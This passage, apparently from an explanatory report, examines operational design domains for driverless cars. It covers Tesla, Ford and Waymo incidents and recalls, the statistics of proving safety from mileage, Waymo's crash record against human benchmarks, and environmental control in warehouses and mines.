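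A Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot hit another crossing lorry at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, also killing the car's driver. Tesla told the NTSB that operating limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. The NTSB disagreed, and its 2020 report listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking for such restrictions.

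Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, and updated their software with more warnings and checks on the driver. The update still let drivers use Autopilot's steering off motorways. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

Ford enforces more of the domain in BlueCruise. Its hands-free mode works only on approved, mapped motorways, and a camera watches the driver's face. Even so, the NTSB found that drivers had been using BlueCruise before two crashes that killed three people in total, in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. In each case, a Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle on a motorway at night.

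Restricting BlueCruise to approved roads could not prevent these crashes, because they happened on approved roads. NHTSA upgraded its own investigation in January 2025 and reported that Ford had programmed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car is traveling at 62 miles an hour or more, to avoid false detections at long range. That reduces needless braking, but it leaves the driver to notice a stopped car, with little time to react at those speeds.

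### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles an hour. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

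Detection therefore worked at least well enough to justify a stop. The main fault was in the response, because on faster roads the software could slow for a possible flood without stopping. Better water sensors alone would not have fixed that.

Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the domain. On the day of the incident, it changed the approved scope of operation for all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when flood risk was high. These restrictions relied on location and weather, which are easier to assess than water depth, but they also withdrew service from some roads that would turn out to be dry.

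The restriction was temporary. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy and told the company to submit an amended report describing it. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The pause went further than the weather controls because it took cars off every street in the affected service areas.

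### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Ordinary freeway traffic is fairly orderly, but road works and police operations differ from those on city streets, and crashes at freeway speeds are more severe.

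The first problems occurred in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

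The filing gives two causes: the system sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car might recognise the cones and still drive between them to avoid something else. To address both causes, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car may be in one. It also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Freeway service began to return on 25 June.

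The incidents continued, with cars entering closed lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three more cars entered a coned-off section on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which gives that date, notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the incidents.

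In another failure, on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. No list of planned road works would have included this closure, so the car had to recognize it on the spot.

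California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued tests with people behind the wheel. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five of its operating areas. The robotics researcher Philip Koopman told The New York Times that losing freeway access would hurt most on trips to airports.

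On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for the closed-lane problem. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary one. Excluding freeways from the domain works because a map can identify them reliably. Excluding only freeways with closures would preserve much more of the service, but the car would first need to recognise every closure.

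Waymo filed a second recall the same day for junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car followed an officer's directions but was involved in a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. The officer's instruction still applied after the officer disappeared from view, so a system that checks its surroundings from moment to moment needs to remember the instruction as well as recognise the gesture.

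### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut power to more than 137,000 customers and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop. GSMinfo reports that many of the cars stopped at these junctions and stayed there.

A stalled car would usually contact a remote operator, who could prompt it to continue. That day the support team received more requests than it could handle. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another held up a fire crew for several minutes on its way to the substation.

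Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually reached the company's other co-chief executive and demanded that it stop the service, which it did. Officials later learned that Waymo cars had stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times that day. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand.

Waymo had planned for dark signals and its cars had a rule for crossing the affected junctions, so the condition was not simply missing from its domain. The clearest failure was in the fallback, which relied on remote staff being available. A stop of a few seconds while an operator answers may be reasonable, but a car that waits longer because the operator is busy with hundreds of others can block an ambulance.

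Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally makes 100 requests for help an hour, and each request takes three minutes. Ten operators can handle 200 an hour, twice the usual demand. If a power cut causes 600 cars to ask for help at once, the operators need three hours to clear the queue, even if no new requests arrive. Adding ten more operators would cut this to an hour and a half, which is still far too long for a car blocking a junction. It would be more useful to let the cars handle most dark traffic signals without asking, or move out of the way before they wait.

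The cars' problems had a common cause, so records of how often one car needs help on an ordinary day would greatly underestimate the demand. Storms, large events and mobile-network failures can also make many cars need help at once. So can a software fault, since every car running the same version may make the same mistake. A developer should estimate how many cars could need a fallback at the same time, as well as how often each one needs it.

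On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. As the crowd went home, Waymo cars blocked junctions and delayed some people for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. In a letter that month, a federal regulator refused to accept emergency scenes as "edge cases", the term companies often use for unusual situations. A fleet of thousands of cars will meet many such scenes, even if each one is unusual for a single car.

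California now lets officials restrict the domain during an emergency. Under 2026 rules, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that cars already in the area must leave and no more may enter. This could stop a blockage from growing, but a stalled car may be unable to leave until an operator helps or someone moves it by hand.

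## Does a restricted domain make safety easier to prove?

Developers restrict where a driverless car operates partly so that they can show it is safe there. Hawkins asks them to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. Hawkins also tells developers to keep reviewing the ODD throughout the system's life, since last year's evidence is of little use if the streets have changed. The argument for restriction therefore has four premises:

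1. The situations inside the ODD are few enough to specify and test.
2. The vehicle can recognise the boundary.
3. The vehicle is safe when it leaves.
4. The world inside the boundary does not drift away from the one the developer tested.

If all four premises hold, good test results inside the ODD are evidence of safety in service. But an assessor who is 95% confident in each premise can be only about 81% confident that all four hold (0.95⁴), if the doubts are independent.

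### Counting the situations

Suppose an ODD has 20 attributes, such as rain, light and lane width, and each can take four values. The number of combinations is

4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion.

If the developer restricts every attribute to two values, the number falls to

2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million.

Halving the choices for each attribute divides the number of tests by about a million. At one simulated test a second, a single computer would need nearly 35,000 years to run the larger set and 12 days to run the smaller one.

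Restricting the domain reduces testing much less if failures depend on only two attributes at a time, such as rain and darkness. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, so the tester has to cover 190 × 16 = 3,040 pairs of values if each attribute has four values, and 190 × 4 = 760 if each has two. The restriction divides the work by only four, and even the larger job was manageable. Restriction helps most when failures depend on many conditions at once.

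Both counts also understate the testing needed. "Cyclists" is one value in a table, but it includes a wobbling child and a courier riding the wrong way. Whether the same cyclist reaches a junction a second earlier or later can also determine whether there is a crash. One successful test of a combination proves little if the car fails in that combination one time in a hundred. Even in a small ODD, the developer can test only a sample of situations and must use statistics to work out which conclusions the sample supports.

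### How many miles without a crash

Let *p* be the probability of a certain kind of crash in any one mile, and suppose that miles are independent. A car then completes *n* miles without such a crash with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the developer needs so many crash-free miles that a car with rate *p* would manage them no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

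The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So the car must drive without a crash for a distance in which a car at the benchmark rate would average three crashes.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to American road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Reported injuries were more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

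These are minimum distances for a fleet with no failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% less deadly than human drivers. The required distance falls when the human fatality rate is higher. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the 275 million miles to about 224 million.

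The formula does not include the size of the ODD. A developer who cuts the number of combinations by a factor of a million still needs 3/*p* miles, and that figure rises if the remaining streets are also safer for human drivers, because *p* is then lower. According to Waymo, human drivers have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Showing that an automated car at least matches them would take 30 million miles without such a crash in Phoenix, but fewer than 8 million in San Francisco.

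Restricting the domain does make each mile more relevant to the safety claim. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. Miles spread over deserts, snow and city centres support only a claim about average safety across those conditions. In a small ODD, most miles come from the kind of driving the claim covers.

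Developers can also reduce the distance by using other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that *n* hours without failure, taken alone, give only about an even chance of another *n*. If engineers are already 95% confident that the design contains no dangerous faults, the same *n* hours make another 10*n* hours without failure likely. A company could therefore test for 10,000 hours, run a small fleet for 100,000, and use that experience to justify a larger one. But the 95% confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can understand learned components in this way.

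### Carrying evidence to another domain

Suppose a car has one crash per million miles on dry roads and five on wet ones. In a city where 10% of its miles are wet, it will average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 crashes per million miles. In a city where 40% are wet, it will average 2.6. The developer can predict the second figure from the first city's record if that record covers both conditions and rain affects the car equally in both cities. If it never rained in the first city, the developer can't make the prediction from that record because it doesn't include a crash rate for wet roads.

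Often an assessor believes, but is not certain, that the new domain is no more dangerous than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much the old evidence is then worth. In their example, an unchanged vehicle drives in one city, first in winter and then in summer, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. A thousand winter scenarios without failure can then replace about 120 summer ones. More winter scenarios soon add almost nothing, because they cannot remove the assessor's doubt about that comparison. Evidence from the easier summer conditions does not support a claim about winter in the same way.

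Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, measured how similar seven American cities are in their roads, population and past crashes, then used Waymo's record in four of them to predict its crash rate in the other three. Boston closely resembles San Francisco, yet its 95% interval ran from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles, and Miami's ran from 0.05 to 11.3. The central estimates look too low, because all three are below 1.2 and the lowest rate in the four original cities was 2.9. Jang also calculated that testing whether this measure of similarity predicts crashes better than a simpler one would take about twelve cities.

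Regulators have to decide without such a test. In summer 2026 California allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties and more than triple its service area in the Los Angeles and Bay Area regions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*. Waymo said it would expand gradually, which could at least let it collect local evidence before most of the new trips take place.

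### Proving that the exit is safe

The 3/*p* rule also applies to detecting exits from the domain. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 exit in 1,000, it must catch about 3,000 in a row. If 1 journey in 1,000 includes an exit, that takes about 3 million journeys. The developer can save time by staging exits, such as roadworks, on a test track, but must then argue that the staged exits resemble real ones.

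The records must also distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log lists only "four failures", an assessor cannot tell whether the monitor missed four dangers or none. They show that even cautious uses of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Classifying the failures is also hard, because when a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

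The developer restricted the domain to avoid an open-ended world, but once the car leaves its ODD, the fallback has to handle part of that world anyway. San Francisco's power cut showed that stopping is not always safe. A driverless car also has to enforce its own limits, and Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that existing safety standards fit this situation badly because they focus on specifically identified hazards and assume human supervision.

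### When the road, the car or the benchmark changes

Even a perfectly defined ODD may be out of date a year later, for example because electric scooters have filled the cycle lanes. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, a lecture on safety engineering, Dietterich (2025) concludes that design is never finished.

The car changes as well. Jang treats each software release as a new risk because an update can change how often the car crashes. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week would need 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles, and would have to keep the same software throughout. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it cannot show that the latest release is as safe as the average.

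The benchmark set by human drivers also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, according to Kalra and Paddock, largely because vehicles improved.

### Events that nobody listed

Philip Koopman's main objection is that rare events can still occur inside any practical boundary. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an early statement of this objection, warns that there may be too many kinds of rare event for developers to make a car safe by driving it and fixing failures as they occur.

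Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles. If there are ten equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about once per million miles, and the developer will soon see and fix them all. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, each turns up about once per billion miles. After 100 million miles the fleet will have met only about 950 of them, and fixing every one of those would still leave about 90% of the danger.

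Excluding snow from the ODD removes surprises that involve snow, but many others can happen on a dry street. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. A car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, then go. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. A catalogue of attributes can list the person, the pole and the sign without capturing the difference between the two scenes. Retraining may not solve such problems even after a developer finds them. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

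The objection is weaker if it relies only on the existence of edge cases. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by the car is an edge case by definition. Even a very safe car would then have edge cases if it ever made a mistake. The total harm caused by the remaining cases is what matters. Koopman accepts this, but thinks cars are at least a decade away from reducing that harm to an acceptable level without human help. Until then, the car must detect when it needs help from a remote assistant. The assistant must understand the scene, have the time and controls to resolve the problem, and seldom make mistakes.

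### Scenario tests, monitoring and micro-ODDs

Testers can simulate dangerous events more often than they occur on the road. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of a car following another that may brake abruptly. Random tests consist almost entirely of uneventful driving. Suppose hard braking occurs in 1 encounter in 10,000 on the road, and the tester includes it in half the simulations. When the tester estimates the real crash rate, each crash that follows hard braking then counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or one five-thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but only for events that somebody thought to simulate and that the simulator reproduces accurately.

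Monitoring after deployment can reveal events that no tester imagined. Dietterich recommends detecting anomalies, near misses and departures from the ODD. If a certain kind of event causes 100 near misses for every crash, a developer who records near misses should discover it about 100 times sooner than one who records only crashes. Some events give no such warning, and an event that occurs once in a billion miles may remain unseen for years.

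Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the domain into smaller parts called micro-ODDs, a term from earlier work. The car's main driving software would still use machine learning, but each micro-ODD would have its own backup guard, a simpler system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking. On a fast road, it might use cameras to see further ahead and slow the car earlier. A separate detector, also verified, would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard.

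This answers part of Koopman's objection, because a guard does not need to recognise an object to avoid hitting it. The main system might classify something ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the guard would detect an obstruction and brake. But the guard would not help with the road worker's sign, because the danger there depends on what the sign means. The division also creates more boundaries to recognise. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is fairly simple and might not require machine learning. That is plausible for telling a motorway from a town street, but much less so for recognising roadworks.

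The proposal would also gain little from mileage evidence alone. Proving the same rate separately in each of ten micro-ODDs would take ten times as many miles. Its advantage depends on the guards being simple enough to verify by analysis.

### Waymo's crash record

A crash record includes the effects of surprises that nobody listed, so it can test the argument for restriction more directly than a catalogue can. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas:

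| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The injury figures count crashes regardless of fault and include anyone hurt, inside or outside the Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo counts such a crash in its most severe category if the police report also classes the injury as serious.

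Waymo takes its human benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, it raises the human rate for any reported injury. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. The other benchmarks are not corrected this way, so they may make human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

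The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Assuming the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so the difference is statistically significant. Results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

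*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

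Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results do not contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the gap between them shows how much the measured benefit depends on what researchers count.

Injury rates are harder to compare when many driverless cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody inside the automated vehicle in 52% of driverless crashes. In a sample of more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was occupied, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap. These percentages measure how often a crash causes injury, not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have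 fallen by a similar proportion to injury crashes. This is good reason to think empty seats explain only part of Waymo's lower injury rate.

The average can also hide who bears the remaining risk. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) points out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department were in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Other failures, such as blocking an ambulance, may not enter a crash rate. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, describes an earlier federal investigation into one such failure, in which a Waymo drove around a school bus while children were getting off.

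The record also applies only to the domain where Waymo collected it. It excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a comparison, so it provided no direct evidence about the closed freeway lanes that later caused problems. The IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system is not adequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

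### Comparisons with all human driving

Comparing every crash in the federal reports with the national average for human drivers would be simpler but could mislead in either direction, because human crash rates vary by city. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet in Phoenix with the same crash rate as the city's human drivers would look 71% safer than human drivers in San Francisco only because of where it drove.

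Differences in reporting can instead make driverless cars look worse. Until 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes, which a person would rarely mention to the police. The IIHS judged only 22% of 736 automated-vehicle crashes on public roads serious enough for a person to report. Comparisons can also mix up crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo explains that comparing its crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure makes its fleet look much worse than it is.

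Even after matching, some differences remain. Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for measuring how the service changes safety on today's roads. Comparing the car with a sober, attentive driver would require a different benchmark, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

### What the data can show about deaths

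Waymo's 271.3 million miles do not prove that its cars reduce deaths, although the total is close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation. The RAND figure applies only to a record with no deaths. It is also based on the national death rate for all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles and lorries, and the right benchmark for passenger cars on city streets would be different. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and does not report them separately.

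A fleet that was 80% less deadly than the national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that it was less deadly than average. Over that distance, human drivers at the average rate would cause about 6.3 deaths and the fleet about 1.3. The fleet could cause at most two deaths and still support the claim with 95% confidence, and it would have an 87% chance of staying within that limit.

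Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that people caused, not any new kinds that the software might cause.

The large reduction in serious injuries probably means fewer deaths, but the size of that benefit is harder to estimate because the usual ratio of deaths to injuries comes from crashes involving human drivers. Jang found that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes, with a much smaller share of single-vehicle crashes and of collisions in which one car turns across another's path. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind.

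## Changing places and habits to suit the machine

Environmental control means altering the surroundings so that a less capable machine can do the job. It goes further than restricting where a machine operates, as a developer does by keeping a car off freeways. In Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, designers marked floors, interlocked doors and built separate lifts for the robots. Warehouses, mines and ports already depend on such changes. On a public street the surroundings include people, so environmental control there can mean changing where people walk and who is at fault when a car hits them.

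### Windscreens, dishwashers and envelopes

*Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, by the economist David Autor (2014), explains environmental control by comparing how windscreens are installed and replaced. Robots fit them in car factories, but repair companies send technicians to replace cracked ones. On the assembly line, each new frame arrives in a known position, with the right glass waiting for it. The technician has to remove broken glass, prepare a used frame and ease the replacement into it. The factory has removed the variation that the technician must deal with.

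Autor takes his title from a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell." A technician can fit a windscreen without being able to describe every movement, so a programmer has no complete set of rules to copy. Engineers can try to get round this with machine learning, which infers the rules from examples, or they can simplify the job until the remaining rules are easy to write. Autor points out that ordinary cars already rely on the second method, since they barely work off smooth ground. Roads, car parks and other sealed surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the contiguous United States, roughly the area of Ohio.

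The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the same process "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011) extends the word to everything people do to fit the world around machines of limited ability. A dishwasher is the standard example. Engineers designed a waterproof box where jets of water clean the dishes, so nobody had to build a robot that stands at a sink.

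In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, Floridi (2019) rates problems on two scales to explain why the box works. Complexity is the amount of computation a problem needs, and difficulty is the physical skill it needs. Tying a shoelace takes few steps but a lot of skill, while washing a pile of dishes takes many steps and little skill. Computers handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so it helps to turn a difficult task into a complex one, even if the machine then has far more steps to carry out. Floridi expects more capable machines to need less enveloping.

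Floridi applied the idea to ironing. A team in Madrid had built TEO, an 80-kilogram humanoid robot that could iron a shirt once someone had put it on the board. He doubted that homes would ever be full of such robots, and expected box-shaped machines such as FoldiMate to do the laundry instead. FoldiMate has since gone out of business. Floridi had acknowledged that these machines might be expensive or unreliable, and enclosing a task does not guarantee that anyone can build the enclosure at a price people will pay.

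In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) argues that an envelope determines whether people should accept a machine as well as whether it will work. Before enclosing a machine, people need to know five things: the data that trained it, the inputs it can receive, its function, its possible outputs and the boundaries within which it operates. They do not need to know how it reaches its decisions. A program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless can remain a black box, as long as its users know, for example, that it was trained mostly on photographs of fair skin. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is even safer because it can only output a legal move, whatever its input.

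Robbins's example of Cortis, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, is less convincing. Robbins argues that if the software misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. This is true only if the lack of an alarm doesn't affect the operator's judgment. An operator who has learned to trust the software may find the lack of an alarm reassuring, so the envelope has to cover the operator's habits too.

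All three accounts fit the dishwasher, but they differ on driverless cars. Autor thought in 2014 that Google's car already ran in a controlled environment, because engineers had mapped every road in advance. He compared it to a train on invisible tracks. Floridi expected driverless cars to become commonplace only when people had enveloped the cars' surroundings. He found a driverless shuttle plausible at an airport, but not a driverless school bus in his village, where the driver has to cope with snow and no phone signal. Robbins thought a proper envelope would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Since nobody was likely to build one, he considered it unethical to deploy the cars.

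Robbins's conclusion has held up poorly. Waymo's cars share city streets with all three groups and have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, and his rule would have kept them off the road. His demand for stated boundaries has held up better, because an ODD supplies them. Autor's train comparison also needs correcting. A map changes what the car has to work out for itself, but it leaves the street as it was, and other people can go on using it as before. Autor's two examples of what would defeat the car were still well chosen, because an unexpected detour and a police officer directing traffic are close to the subjects of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026.

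### Warehouse floors without people

In a conventional warehouse for online retail, workers called pickers hurry along the shelves, climb to reach items and carry them away for packing. Autor wrote in 2014 that no robot could do this job at a reasonable cost, because it takes too much dexterity and skill at recognising objects. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, automated the walking while people still picked the items.

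When goods arrive, the Kiva system's dispatch software sends robots to bring empty shelves to a loading area and specifies exactly where a worker should put each item. A robot then carries the full shelf to a spot the software chooses according to expected demand. When a customer places an order, a robot drives under the right shelf, lifts it slightly off the floor and takes it to a packing station. A laser pointer shows the worker which item to take. The robot then returns the shelf, perhaps to a different place.

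The robots need very little ability because the designers have removed almost everything a robot might have to recognise. The shelves are uniform and the floor is level. Each robot works out its position from coded markers on the floor. A fence keeps people out, so nearly everything that moves is another robot whose route is already in the software. If an item falls off a shelf, a technician can go in wearing a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down and avoid the area.

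Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and was using robots at more than 300 sites. It also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that directs the robots' traffic, and expected it to cut their travel time by 10%. Such a model is much easier to build for a closed floor, where one company controls every vehicle, than for a city.

The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, criticised Autor for treating environmental control and machine learning as separate routes, since engineers could simplify a place and then train a machine on data collected there. Danaher also thought people underrate robots that do not resemble workers. A company might replace a house painter with a swarm of spraying drones, and a robot that only moves shelves might be part of a larger system that eventually does the whole job.

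In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch that Amazon says can pick and stow about three-quarters of the kinds of item it stocks. Other robots bring the shelves to Vulcan's station, so it does not have to cross the building or find the right aisle, and it always works with the same sort of fabric compartment. Autor was right about the robots of 2014, but the controlled floor proved a good place to develop a more capable one.

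### Driverless trucks in mines

An open-pit mine suits driverless vehicles because one company owns the roads, decides who may use them and moves the same material all day. A driverless haul truck finds its position by satellite and follows a surveyed route. Every other vehicle in the area, including the supervisor's pickup, carries equipment that reports its position, so the control system can slow or stop a truck before their paths cross. Gates and earth banks keep out vehicles without this equipment. The truck uses its own sensors to detect other obstacles, such as fallen rocks, and normally stops until someone has dealt with them.

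A self-driving car in a city has to identify a cyclist from camera images and laser scans, then predict where the cyclist will go. The mine avoids most of this problem by requiring its traffic to carry transmitters. A city could do the same only by requiring everyone to carry one. Robbins warns of this possibility because people who refused a transmitter to protect their privacy would become invisible to the machines.

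Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each driverless truck at its iron ore mines in Western Australia worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and haulage cost about 15% less. These are the company's own estimates, and the driverless trucks may have had easier routes. Much of the gain probably comes from working through breaks and shift changes. The figures are therefore evidence for removing the driver, which the fenced site allows, but weak evidence of how well the trucks drive.

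A mine can control only part of its environment. A fence keeps out unequipped vehicles, but rain still makes the roads slippery, so the mine also needs limits on the weather vehicles can operate in and crews to maintain the road surface.

### Are automated ports more productive?

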